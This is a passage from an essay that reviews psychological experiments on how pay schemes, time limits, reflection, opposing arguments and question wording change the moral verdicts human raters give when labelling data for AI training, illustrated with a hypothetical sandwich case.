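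To separate the two, Frank and colleagues showed some workers the current score beside each option. In the dice task, these workers' reported rolls had the most honest-looking distribution, but it did not differ significantly from that of workers who heard only the announcement. In another task, workers chose how much they should earn for completing a quiz, from 10 cents to $1. Those who could see the scores asked for $1 less often and for 80 cents more often. Frank and colleagues interpret this as an improvement, but workers who can see which answer scores best may choose it for that reason. For example, if Marta could see the scores for "wrong" and "acceptable", she could pick the higher one without consulting her own opinion.

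The best evidence that the payments themselves matter comes from Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, which had no announcement and no request for honesty. Participants saw only how much each answer paid, based on scores from the previous experiment. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer than the earlier group on ordinary pay. However, the experiment had only 27 participants, and the comparison group came from a different experiment.

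They may also have learned a simpler lesson than honesty, that claiming to know unfamiliar things loses money. The two lessons led to the same answers in that survey but could lead to different ones in moral cases, because raters paid after each case would learn which kinds of verdict tend to score well. If lenient verdicts kept turning out more common than predicted, a rater could earn more by giving lenient verdicts, whatever she believed.

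Announcing BTS without calculating the scores would deceive raters, even if the announcement is useful and the formula adds nothing. Weaver and Prelec discuss a similar method called the bogus pipeline, in which researchers connect participants to a machine and falsely tell them that it can detect lies. People often answer more truthfully, but the deception is ethically objectionable, as it would be with BTS. Neville and Williams's results also suggest that an announcement can move answers in a direction that researchers did not expect.

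### Bonuses for matching known answers

None of these trials tested BTS on moral labels for training AI. The studies of philosophical cases came closest, because some of their online participants made moral judgments about torture and blame.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that AI developers currently rely on human raters' honor or on cumbersome checks by experts. They propose instead that the developer mix in "golden questions", whose answers it already knows, and pay a bonus on top of the basic wage to raters who do well enough on them.

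In one version of their model, a rater pays attention to a question with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks an answer at random. Suppose attentive raters give the expected answer to a golden question 95% of the time. The probability that a rater matches it is then

$$0.95\,\theta + 0.5\,(1-\theta)$$

If the bonus requires 17 matches out of 20, a fully attentive rater will earn it about 98% of the time, compared with about 16% for a rater who pays attention to half the questions.

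The same formula shows why golden questions need nearly certain answers. If attentive raters were evenly split on a question, everyone would match the expected answer half the time, so the match rate couldn't be used to measure effort. Liu and colleagues add that golden questions should look like ordinary ones. Otherwise, raters could save their effort for the questions that affect their pay.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on Prolific with questions about which chatbot replies people preferred. The golden questions revealed participants' behavior better than traditional attention checks, which tell people to select a particular answer. But adding more golden questions has limited benefit, because raters adjust their effort to the test. In an ideal scheme, the developer could dictate effort. With $n$ golden questions, the gap between the actual scheme and this ideal shrinks in proportion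 to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, much more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistical theory.

For moral questions, the "known" answer is the opinion of the client, its experts or earlier raters. The model assumes that all attentive raters have the same probability of giving each answer, so it doesn't account for someone who reads carefully but consistently disagrees. A rater who disagrees with the client on four of the 20 golden questions can match at most 16 if he answers honestly, so he will never earn the bonus, however carefully he reads.

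The way developers choose golden questions could make this worse. Liu and colleagues select theirs with the help of a reward model, which is likely to be most confident where earlier raters agreed most. If those raters agreed because one answer sounded respectable, the developer could end up paying new raters to repeat a performative judgment.

It would be safer to use only moral cases that almost nobody disputes, such as the freezer prank. The developer would also need cases where "acceptable" is the obvious answer, such as an employee eating a lunch she brought from home, because otherwise Priya could earn the bonus by clicking "wrong" every time. These cases can show whether raters are reading, but not whether they are giving their real opinion of the sandwiches.

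## Experiments on time, delay and instructions to reflect

A developer can change how long raters spend on a case and what they do with that time, instead of changing what they earn. This is the obvious remedy for Joel, who called the employee's act wrong after four seconds. The developer could stop hurrying him, make him wait, ask him to reflect or give reasons, or show him arguments against the verdict he is inclined to give. Psychologists have tried all four, mostly on students and online participants judging invented dilemmas, and only showing people opposing arguments has changed their moral verdicts with any consistency.

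### Answering in a hurry

Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, asked 1,500 Americans whether ten statements about themselves were true, such as "I have never deliberately said something that hurt someone's feelings". The statements came from a scale that measures social desirability bias. Few people can honestly claim so much virtue, so a high score suggests that someone is flattering themselves. Half the participants had to answer each question within 11 seconds, and the other half had to think for more than 11 seconds before answering.

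The hurried group gave 5.07 flattering answers out of ten on average, and the slow group gave 4.72. A second study with another 1,500 people found a similar gap, 4.89 against 4.61. Both differences are small, between a tenth and a seventh of a standard deviation. The true effect of speed may be larger, because only 43% of the slow group in the first study followed the instruction, and adjusting for this nearly doubled the gap.

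In a follow-up with 1,500 participants, requiring people to take their time did not significantly change their scores (4.55, compared with 4.72 for those given no instruction about time). A developer can therefore expect to gain something by removing existing time pressure, but not by adding a minimum time. Time pressure can exist without a countdown, since raters who are paid a fixed sum per case also have a reason to rush.

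The second study tested a possible explanation for this effect of hurry. Many people believe that everyone's true self is good, so hurried participants might have been describing that better self. Participants read seven stories about people who suddenly started behaving well or badly, and said how far the new behavior reflected the person's deepest nature. In the slow group, those who saw the true self as good also gave more flattering answers about themselves. In the hurried group this link disappeared, and even people with a darker view of human nature tended to flatter themselves. Protzko and colleagues conclude that presenting oneself well is a habit people fall back on when they have no time to think.

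If they are right, a snap judgment can also be performative, as Priya's was. But the studies don't rule out a more mundane explanation. Someone who doesn't remember an occasion when they hurt a person on purpose will deny ever having done so, and the hurried group took less than five seconds per statement. A failure to remember would also lead people to answer "false" to statements worded the other way, such as "There have been occasions when I took advantage of someone". On this account, the hurried participants were sincere but careless, like Joel.

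Either way, they were describing their own characters, not judging someone else's act. The evidence on how people judge others' acts is less reliable. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found that a time limit made people less willing to approve of a questionable act that served a greater good. According to Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, such effects have been difficult to replicate.

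### Waiting two minutes

The clearest test of delay comes from *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements* (Corral and Rutchick, 2023, *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology*), which reports four experiments on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch version, pulling a lever diverts it to a side track where it will kill one person, and most people accept this. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people reject this. Corral and Rutchick chose these versions because earlier research suggests that the footbridge version provokes a stronger moral intuition and more emotion.

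Their third and fourth experiments, with 1,001 and 1,029 online participants, compared five procedures. Some people judged the case at once, and some waited two minutes first. Others read nine arguments against the usual verdict, either with no wait or with a two-minute wait before or after reading. Everyone then rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible).

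Waiting alone had no detectable effect on either dilemma in either experiment, though each group had only about 100 people, so a small effect could have gone undetected. During the wait, the dilemma was off the screen, participants were told only to wait, and those at home were free to look at their phones. Disabling the "submit" button for two minutes would create very similar conditions, so these results give no reason to think that Joel would use the time to reconsider the sandwiches.

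Corral and Rutchick warn against generalizing from two minutes to the hours or days people often take to make real decisions. Some studies, such as *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, have collected judgments a week apart, but they tested whether verdicts last, not whether waiting improves them.

### Asking for reflection

Order and wording still influenced the professional philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study when they were told to reflect. The researchers made some participants pause before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, which is what someone should do to notice that a verdict depends on the wording. Corral and Rutchick add that participants who reflected were slightly less willing than others to approve of pushing the man, and no different on the switch, so if anything, reflection moved them further toward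 the usual answer.

Some philosophers dismiss surveys of people's reactions to thought experiments because they think only judgments made after careful reflection count. Markus Kneer and co-authors call this the reflection defense, and in 2022 they examined it in five studies with more than 1,800 participants. When they encouraged people to reflect carefully, they got the same answers as under ordinary survey conditions. Defenders can reply that a philosopher's reflection takes months and involves objections from colleagues, which a survey can't reproduce. Even if this reply is right, it doesn't help a developer whose raters have a few minutes per case.

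Another approach is to put people in a reflective mood beforehand. In the first experiment of Paxton, Ungar and Greene's *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, before judging moral dilemmas. They then gave more verdicts that favored the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result, both of which failed.

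### Asking for reasons

Asking people to think about their reasons has produced a more reliable effect than just asking them to think. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments, two of them preregistered, comparing people who thought about reasons for their choices with people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions.

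The usual trolley dilemmas can't show what such an instruction changes. Someone who refuses to push the man may be obeying a rule against killing, may not care much about the numbers, or may prefer to do nothing whenever a choice is hard. Ng and co-authors separated these with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It treats a verdict as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability $C$, a person follows the consequences. If not, then with probability $N$ they follow the moral norm. If they do neither, then with probability $I$ they choose inaction. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability that someone approves of acting is

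$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

Other versions of each dilemma reverse the norm, the balance of good and harm, or both, so the researchers have enough equations to estimate all three numbers.

Thinking about reasons raised $N$ in all three experiments, however long people took. It had no reproducible effect on $C$ or $I$. For example, if $C$ is 0.25, $N$ is 0.4 and $I$ is 0.5, about 48% of people would approve of the act. If thinking about reasons raised $N$ to 0.6, approval would fall to 40%, even though people were no less concerned about the consequences.

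This conflicts with what Paxton and co-authors reported for the reflective mood, where thinking favored the greater good. Ng and co-authors argue that what people reflect on matters as well as how much. Their result may arise because norms are easy to put into words. "It's against the rules" comes to mind more readily than an estimate of how much food the store would waste if staff had nothing to gain from the leftovers. If so, a box asking Joel to explain himself could strengthen his first reaction to the words "company rules". A developer who adds such a box should expect it to change the mix of verdicts, and shouldn't assume that it only filters out hasty ones.

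### Reading the other side

People who reflect alone may just collect reasons for what they already think. Counter-attitudinal reasoning is meant to prevent this by having them consider arguments against the verdict they are inclined to give.

Paxton and co-authors' second experiment used a story about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex. People tend to condemn the pair even though the story leaves out the usual harms. Each of 142 participants from a Harvard study pool read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defense. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which the siblings' use of contraception had ruled out. The weak one was roughly that lovemaking adds to the love in the world. Some participants judged the siblings immediately, and others had two minutes to reflect first. The strong argument was more persuasive than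 the weak one, but only among participants who had the two minutes.

That result, which suggested that time lets people tell good arguments from bad ones, has not held up. In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students, more than twice the original number. Ratings ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

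| Time to reflect | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument had an advantage of about 0.15 points with or without the extra time, which could be due to chance. The published paper, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares the original's title, adds a second replication with 717 students. In that replication, the strong argument had a significant but very small effect, and extra time again made no difference to it.

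The replications differ somewhat from the original. In the first, the most common rating was the lowest possible, which suggests that many students held their views too firmly for a paragraph to change them. The students also answered on their phones in lecture halls with classmates nearby. Herec and colleagues had asked them to sit apart, but concede that some may have been afraid to call incest acceptable. Still, both replications deserve more weight than the original because they were preregistered and much larger.

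Corral and Rutchick's results are more encouraging. In their first two experiments, with 802 and 803 people, some participants read eight arguments against the usual verdict, some read eight for it, and some read four of each. Participants ticked the arguments they were considering and then gave their verdict. The table combines these experiments with the two that included a delay.

| Before giving a verdict, participants | Switch (most people accept) | Footbridge (most people reject) |
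|---|---|---|
| Only waited | No change in 2 of 2 experiments | No change in 2 of 2 |
| Read arguments for the usual verdict | No change in 2 of 2 | No change in 2 of 2 |
| Read arguments for both sides | Less accepting in 2 of 2 | No change in 2 of 2 |
| Read arguments against the usual verdict | Less accepting in 4 of 4 | More accepting in 1 of 4 |

The changes on the switch were at least a third of a standard deviation, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. They were largest when people read the arguments and then waited. Those participants averaged 3.94 in the third experiment and 3.73 in the fourth, compared with about 4.3 to 4.4 for people who judged straight after reading. The reported effect sizes imply an average of about 4.8 or higher for people who read nothing, so reading and then waiting lowered the average by around a point. A delay therefore seems to increase the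 effect once people have new material to think about. People who waited before reading changed no more than people who read without waiting.

Participants may have taken the one-sided lists as a hint about what the researchers think, and followed it. The balanced lists partly address this concern, because they shifted verdicts on the switch about as much as the one-sided lists did. Participants who saw both kinds of argument even ticked more arguments for the usual verdict than against it (an average of 2.1 compared with 1.6). Corral and Rutchick suggest that people think of the supporting reasons without help, so only the opposing ones are new to them.

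The arguments also opposed the usual verdict, which was not necessarily the participant's own. Someone who already thought it wrong to pull the lever read arguments for that view. The researchers did not ask for a verdict before the reading, so they can't say how many people changed their minds and how many only became more extreme. People may also have become less sure. The lowest averages were very close to 4, the middle of the scale, and participants who read only opposing arguments tended to report less confidence.

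It is also unclear why judgments about the footbridge dilemma did not change. Corral and Rutchick attribute this to its stronger intuition, but they did not vary the strength of the intuition directly, and the two dilemmas differ in other ways. Judgments were similarly stable in *Just wrong?*, a study of people who can't justify their moral verdicts, which asked participants for a judgment, discussed it with them and asked again. Of the 42 people in its first study, 37 condemned the most widely rejected act before the discussion, and the same number did so afterwards.

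For the sandwich case, these experiments support showing raters an equal number of arguments on each side, in random order, and then making them wait. Joel would learn that the food was going in the bin and have time to take it in. Marta would still have her reason to click "wrong", although seeing the lenient arguments on the client's own screen might reassure her that the client doesn't regard them as disgraceful. That is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was worried about a client.

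### Anger and punishment

In trolley cases, people judge whether a drastic act is permissible. Raters more often have to judge how bad someone's behavior was, and sometimes what should happen to that person. Anger plays a larger part in these judgments, and people are commonly advised to cool off before making them.

Most cooling-off experiments, which put a delay between a provocation and the response, use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. The second player can accept the split, or reject it so that neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs the second player money and punishes the proposer, so researchers often treat it as moral punishment.

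In "Let me sleep on it" (2011), Grimm and Mengel found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 65% to 75% after a delay of about ten minutes. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg had found in 2001 that an hour's delay made no difference. In 2015 Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz tried a full day, which reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes but not when they were dividing cash. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues review this literature in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) and find it inconsistent. In one experiment, rejections increased after a delay.

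The result is also hard to interpret. A player who accepts a low offer after ten minutes may have decided that it was less unfair than it first seemed, or may still think it unfair but want the money.

Philippsen and colleagues therefore used a game that separates the two decisions. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each gains 10 cents. If only one does, the defector gains 20 cents and the cooperator loses 10. Each player can then pay a few cents to take ten times as much from the other. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new partner, although the partners were computer programs.

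Hurried people may also punish at random, so the researchers had to separate punishment aimed at defectors from punishment of just anyone. Let $b$ be the probability that a player punishes whatever the partner did, which shows up in punishment after both players cooperate. Let $P$ be the probability that a cooperator punishes a defector for defecting. Cooperators then punish defectors at a total rate of

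$$P + (1-P)\,b$$

Suppose that 64% of exploited cooperators punish. If $b$ is 10%, $P$ must be 60%. If time pressure raises $b$ to 28% while the total stays at 64%, $P$ must have fallen to 50%, a change that can't be detected from the total alone.

In the first experiment, 104 people had five seconds to decide, while 102 had unlimited time and were encouraged to think carefully. Time pressure lowered $P$ and raised $b$, so hurried people punished less selectively. In the second experiment, with 508 people, a 30-second pause with an instruction to deliberate raised $P$. Deliberation also made players who had defected themselves punish other defectors more, which the researchers call hypocritical punishment.

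In the third experiment, all 527 participants had the pause and were told what to think about. Those told to consider whether the partner had behaved unfairly and deserved punishment had a higher $P$ than those told to consider whether punishing would be profitable. No group chose its own topic, so it isn't clear which instruction made the difference. All these effects were small, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiments.

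These results don't contradict the finding that a delay alone doesn't change trolley verdicts, because the second experiment combined the pause with an instruction to deliberate. But we can't safely assume that a pause makes people more lenient, since people who thought for longer punished defectors more unless the researchers directed their attention to their own money. This applies only loosely to raters, because they judge strangers who have done them no harm, while a participant who had just lost 10 cents to a defector may have wanted revenge.

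### When reflection drives people apart

*Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023) reports that people agreed less about what was fair after considering the morality of their choices, although developers often hope that careful raters will agree more. The laboratory experiment, at the University of Bonn, had 640 participants. Half of them, the deciders, made 36 choices about how to divide tokens between themselves and another person. In each, they could take the option that paid them most, or give up 10 tokens to raise or lower the other person's payment. Before learning whether they would be deciders, some participants went through all 36 choices and privately stated which option was morally right.

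Deciders who had done this were much less selfish, giving up 71 tokens on average, compared with 37 for those who had not. But their ideals conflicted. Some thought it right to maximize the total, taking 100 tokens and leaving the other person 204 when they could have taken 110 and left 120. Others thought it right to reduce inequality, taking 80 and leaving 96 when they could have taken 90 and left 180. As a result, the spread of choices between these ideals grew by a third.

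Kurschilgen explains this with a simple model. People balance three things: money, with weight $m$, doing what others do, with weight $c$, and their own moral ideal, with weight $w$. If two people differ only in their ideals, $x$ and $y$, the gap between their actions is

$$\frac{w}{m+c+w}\,\lvert x-y\rvert$$

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, their actions are a quarter as far apart as their ideals. If reflection doubles $w$, the fraction rises to two-fifths. Their ideals haven't changed, but their shared interest in money now hides less of their disagreement.

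Part of the effect may have come from a wish to be consistent, because the screen reminded deciders of the opinions they had stated earlier. Raters' verdicts don't usually cost them money, so the pull they share is more likely to be respectability, which leads Marta and Tom to the same label for different reasons. If reflection led Marta to give her own opinion more weight, she and Tom would start to disagree. The stated moral opinions differed even more than the paid choices did, and they are closer to a rater's task.

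A developer who measured label quality by how often raters agree, or who paid raters for matching each other, would see this as a loss.

### Whether the new verdict is better

Reading opposing arguments made people less willing to pull the lever and, in one experiment, more willing to push the man, so their verdicts on the two cases came closer together. Corral and Rutchick describe these verdicts as more objective, but their experiments show only that the verdicts were less typical. Treating the cases more similarly is an improvement if they are morally alike because each trades one life for five. Many philosophers think they are not alike, because pushing the man uses him as a tool. The arguments may therefore have helped people correct an inconsistency or made them lose sight of a real difference.

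None of these trolley experiments included a later follow-up to check whether participants still stood by their answers. Opposing arguments change verdicts, but it isn't known whether the new verdicts last beyond the session.

Paxton and co-authors' design offers a way to test for reflection without deciding which verdict is correct. People who are weighing a case should respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, whichever side the arguments support. Researchers still have to judge which arguments are good, but that is usually less contentious than judging the case itself. The failure of the replications is disappointing mainly because two minutes of thought did not make the students any more discriminating about arguments.

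A shift toward "acceptable" deserves particular suspicion because researchers have often taken it as a sign of thought. People who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test are more likely to call it permissible to sacrifice one person to save many. But Gouiran and Cova point out that these people are not more likely to call the sacrifice obligatory, though they should be if they had reasoned that one ought to save the most lives. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, Gouiran and Cova found that people with a more reflective style were also more lenient about minor wrongs in clear-cut cases. This leniency accounted for at least part of the link between reflective style and verdicts on the dilemmas.

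These are correlations between people, so they don't show that making Joel reflect would make him lenient. But they suggest that raters can answer "acceptable" out of a general reluctance to condemn. A developer could check for this by using the same procedure on the freezer prank, with a few arguments in its defense. If raters also start to find the prank acceptable, the procedure is making them more lenient in general, and the developer could learn little about the sandwiches from a softer label.

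Tom's case is harder because he had already thought about the employee and concluded that she acted wrongly. If he changes his label after reading four arguments about food waste, he may have noticed a consideration he had overlooked, or he may have deferred to a list somebody else wrote. The label would be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell would be to ask Tom again when he no longer has the list in front of him.

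## Experiments on how the question is worded

A developer can also change the question without changing raters' pay or time. One option is first-person framing, which asks raters to imagine themselves as the person who acts or is affected, instead of asking them to judge a stranger. This is meant to make raters take the case more seriously. But the term covers several different questions, and experiments on one provide little evidence about the others.

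| What the question asks for | The sandwich case |
|---|---|
| A verdict on someone else | Is it acceptable for the employee to take the sandwiches? |
| A verdict on oneself in an imagined case | You are closing the store. Is it acceptable for you to take the sandwiches? |
| A prediction of one's own conduct | Would you take the sandwiches? |
| A verdict from the person affected | You own the store. Is it acceptable for your employee to take the sandwiches? |
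| One's own opinion, as opposed to the usual one | Do you yourself think it is acceptable, whatever others think? |
| A guess about other people's opinions | Do most people think it is acceptable? |
| A verdict on one's own past | Think of a time you took something your employer was throwing away. Was that acceptable? |

A person can sincerely give different answers to these questions. Tom thinks the employee acted wrongly, but he might admit that he would take the sandwiches himself after a long shift, and guess that most people see no harm in it. A developer could therefore get a more lenient label from Tom by changing the wording, even though Tom had not changed his mind.

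### Imagining yourself as the one who acts

In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) argue that people judge others by different moral standards than they would apply to themselves in the same situation. They gave Florida State University students the switch version of the trolley problem, in which throwing a switch kills one worker and saves five, and asked whether throwing it was morally permissible. Some students read that "you" were standing by the switch, and others read that "John" was. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog (2013), 43 students read the first version and 42 read the second. The share who said it was permissible differed by 25 percentage points between the versions, but with groups that small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 points.

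Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave the same case to 49 professional philosophers. They also gave 40 students and 62 philosophers a case in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, but will release the rest if a visitor kills one himself. In this case they asked whether the visitor was morally *obligated* to kill the villager. The table shows the share who answered yes.

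| Case and participants | "You" | "John" or "Jim" |
|---|---|---|
| Switch is permissible, students | 65% | 90% |
| Switch is permissible, philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Killing one villager is obligatory, students | 19% | 53% |
| Killing one villager is obligatory, philosophers | 36% | 9% |

Students were less willing to approve of the killing when the question cast them as the killer, and philosophers were more willing. Tobia and colleagues treat both results as bias, because an act can hardly be permissible for John but forbidden for you if everything else is the same. They concede that the wording might reflect a morally relevant difference. For example, philosophers might believe they have better motives than the average bystander, but someone would have to show that they believe this and that it is true.

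The students may have answered as they did because they wanted to look good. Feltz, Harris and Perez, in *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions*, suggest that people care about how their own behavior appears and much less about how John's does, so they hesitate to approve of a killing when they would be the one doing it. If that is right, first-person wording made the students' verdicts more performative. None of these experiments tested this explanation, though, and applying it to the philosophers would require another assumption, perhaps that they think being willing to sacrifice one for five makes them look clear-headed.

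The reversal matters more to a developer than its cause, because if the direction of the effect depends on who the raters are, the developer can't correct for it by assuming that "you" makes people stricter.

### What you would do and what you think is right

Questions of the form "Would you…?" don't ask for a moral verdict, although researchers have often used them as if they did. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students first "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?" about each of 15 dilemmas. On average, students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so they sometimes said they would do things they had just called unacceptable. The two wordings gave the same results on nine control questions with no moral content, such as whether to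 repair a television or buy a new one for the same price.

The gap reversed when the victim was close to the student.

| Person who would be sacrificed | "Is it acceptable?" | "Would you?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | 38% | 30% |
| More distant relative | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

Who the victim was made a 28-point difference to what students said they would do and a 12-point difference to what they called acceptable, while the number of people saved affected both answers about equally. The paper prints the victim figures under the wrong caption, but the row labels match its description of the victims.

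All the students answered the two questions one after the other, which may have encouraged them to make the answers differ. But other studies suggest that the two questions measure different things. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, people were more inclined to say they would make a sacrifice when the action seemed likely to work, but the perceived chance of success had no detectable effect on what they judged acceptable.

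Answers to "Would you?" therefore depend more on personality, loyalty and practical doubts than answers to "Is it acceptable?" do. "Would you?" may suit a developer who wants a chatbot to predict what people would really do in a crisis, but a developer who wants moral verdicts should ask whether the act is acceptable. "Would you?" also raises the stakes for a rater like Marta, because an employer might ask "Would you take stock against the rules?" at a job interview.

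### Judging something you really did

Imagined cases are a weak test of first-person judgment, because the rater has done nothing that needs defending. Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024) used real misconduct in *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*. They interviewed 60 American undergraduates about the last time they had done something that could count as cheating, such as copying parts of an essay from Wikipedia. They turned each account into a story of about 220 words that gave the student a different name and included their reasons for the act. Another 60 students each judged eight of these stories.

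The students did not judge themselves especially leniently. Of the 60 who had cheated, 41 (68%) said at the interview that their act was not okay, although only 25 recalled thinking so when they cheated. Of the 32 asked who was responsible, 28 said they were at least partly responsible. On a scale from really bad to really good, students rated their own acts slightly more harshly than other students did.

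Waltzer and colleagues conclude that people judge their own acts and other people's by similar principles, but their evidence that people agree on particular acts is weak. The outside judge gave the same verdict as the cheater in 59% of 480 cases. If the judges condemned 68% of the acts, as the cheaters did, the two would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Some of the disagreement may arise because the cheater remembers the whole event, while the judge has read only one page about it.

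The students' harshness could also be a performance. A researcher was interviewing them face to face and recording them, and "I shouldn't have done it" is the respectable thing to say about cheating. An anonymous version of the interview would show how much regret the students expressed only because a researcher was listening.

Details of the case made a much larger difference than who was judging. In a third study, Waltzer and colleagues rewrote 16 of the stories so that each consideration judges had mentioned, such as how much effort the student had made or whether the teacher allowed collaboration, counted for or against the act. The 98 new participants called the act okay 61% of the time in the favorable versions and 33% of the time in the unfavorable ones. Developers may therefore do better to focus on which details a case includes, such as whether the sandwiches will be thrown away,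 than on whether it says "you" or "the employee".

AI researchers have also collected real-life cases. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) assembled 32,000 anecdotes with 625,000 verdicts from members of an online community, and found that many of the situations divided opinion. The cheating study suggests that the people involved may judge their own conduct quite differently from the community.

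### Leniency toward oneself

The main objection to first-person wording is that people may judge themselves leniently, and that thinking it over may make them more lenient. In an experiment published in 2008, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno told participants about two tasks, a short, easy survey and a long set of tedious problems. Some participants could choose a task for themselves and leave the other to the next person, or let a computer decide at random. Most gave themselves the easy one. They then rated how fairly they had acted, while other participants watched a stranger make the same choice and rated the stranger. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* reports that the two groups had 42 and 43 people.

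People rated the selfish choice as fairer when they had made it themselves than when a stranger had. But participants who had to remember seven digits while giving their ratings judged their own choice as harshly as a stranger's. Northeastern University (2008), where the research took place, quotes DeSteno's conclusion that "hypocrisy emerges from deliberative processes". People apparently see at once that they have been unfair, and need spare attention to convince themselves otherwise.

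In *working to ignore our vice*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) suggested more generally that reflection sometimes makes people behave better and sometimes only helps them excuse what they have already done. He was not sure which happens more often. A rater who once took food home from a job might at first think that the employee acted wrongly, then remember her own case and reason her way to "acceptable". She would have thought carefully and would stand by the verdict, but she would have reached it to protect her opinion of herself.

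This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Protzko and colleagues, in which hurried people flattered themselves more. But Protzko's participants were describing their character in general, while Valdesolo and DeSteno's had just done something unfair and didn't need to search their memories for it.

The leniency may be less dependable than the 2008 experiment suggests. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated an earlier experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno with 610 participants instead of the original 76. It used tasks similar to those in the 2008 experiment and compared how people judged themselves, members of their own group and members of another group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* reports that, once the researchers excluded people who had volunteered for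 the harder task, participants generally thought members of the other group had acted as fairly as they themselves had. Only people who identified strongly with their group favored it. The replication did not include the memory task, so it did not test whether deliberation produces the leniency.

Other evidence suggests that people need a real stake before they excuse themselves. In a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *hypocrisy in the lab*, people said what they thought was fair in several games, played the games for money a week later, and then stated their principles again. They adjusted their principles to fit the role they had been given and the choices they had made. People who had behaved selfishly from a strong bargaining position adjusted theirs the most.

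Feltz and colleagues compared a real stake with an imagined one. In their first experiment, participants could move money into an account that paid them more but took money from another participant. The 15 people in the analysis gave an average of 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they had caused this loss intentionally. When someone else did the same to them, they gave an average of 3.73. In a second experiment, 46 online participants only imagined being a company chairman whose program harms the environment. They rated the harm as equally intentional (5.83 out of 7) whether they or someone else was the chairman.

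The first experiment was very small and asked about intention rather than right and wrong. The people judging someone else had also just lost money to that person, so part of the gap may come from being the victim, a perspective that the question to the store's owner would also bring in. Still, the contrast suggests that "imagine you are the employee" is unlikely to make raters excuse themselves much, though asking about their own past is riskier.

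### Third-person and forgiving wording

Survey researchers often recommend the opposite of first-person framing. When respondents want to protect their self-image, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking about other people or using forgiving wording, which opens with a remark that makes the less flattering answer easier to give. For the sandwich case, the remark might be "People differ over whether staff may take food that is being thrown away."

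The evidence for both is mixed. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Fisher as showing that questions about other people often produce more reports of sensitive traits, but they consider the evidence too scarce for a clear verdict on the method. For forgiving wording they review five studies:

- In 2006 Belli and co-authors found that people reported somewhat more accurately whether they had voted when the answer options let them save face.
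- Catania and co-authors found in 1996 that supportive wording increased reports of sensitive sexual behavior.
- Peter and Valkenburg found no overall effect in 2011 on reports of using sexual media. Reports did rise among people who scored high on a scale of social desirability.
- Näher and Krumpal tried forgiving wording on four topics in 2012, including drunk driving and cheating on a partner, and found no consistent difference from a plain question.
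- In 2015 Kaplan and Yu found that forgiving descriptions made a topic seem *more* sensitive, especially to the interviewers.

Only the voting study is described as improving accuracy. The increases in reports of sexual behavior may only mean that respondents gave the answer the introduction suggested. That risk is more serious for moral verdicts, because a forgiving introduction can also act as an argument. Raters who read "Many people take home food that would otherwise be thrown away" learn that the act is common, and some will treat that as a reason to think it harmless. Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping such introductions under about 25 words and leaving out words like "responsible" and "good". A developer could also write a second introduction that leans the other way, such as "Many people follow their employer's rules about leftover food", and give each version to half the raters.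 If verdicts follow whichever introduction raters read, the wording is swaying their judgments rather than helping them answer candidly.

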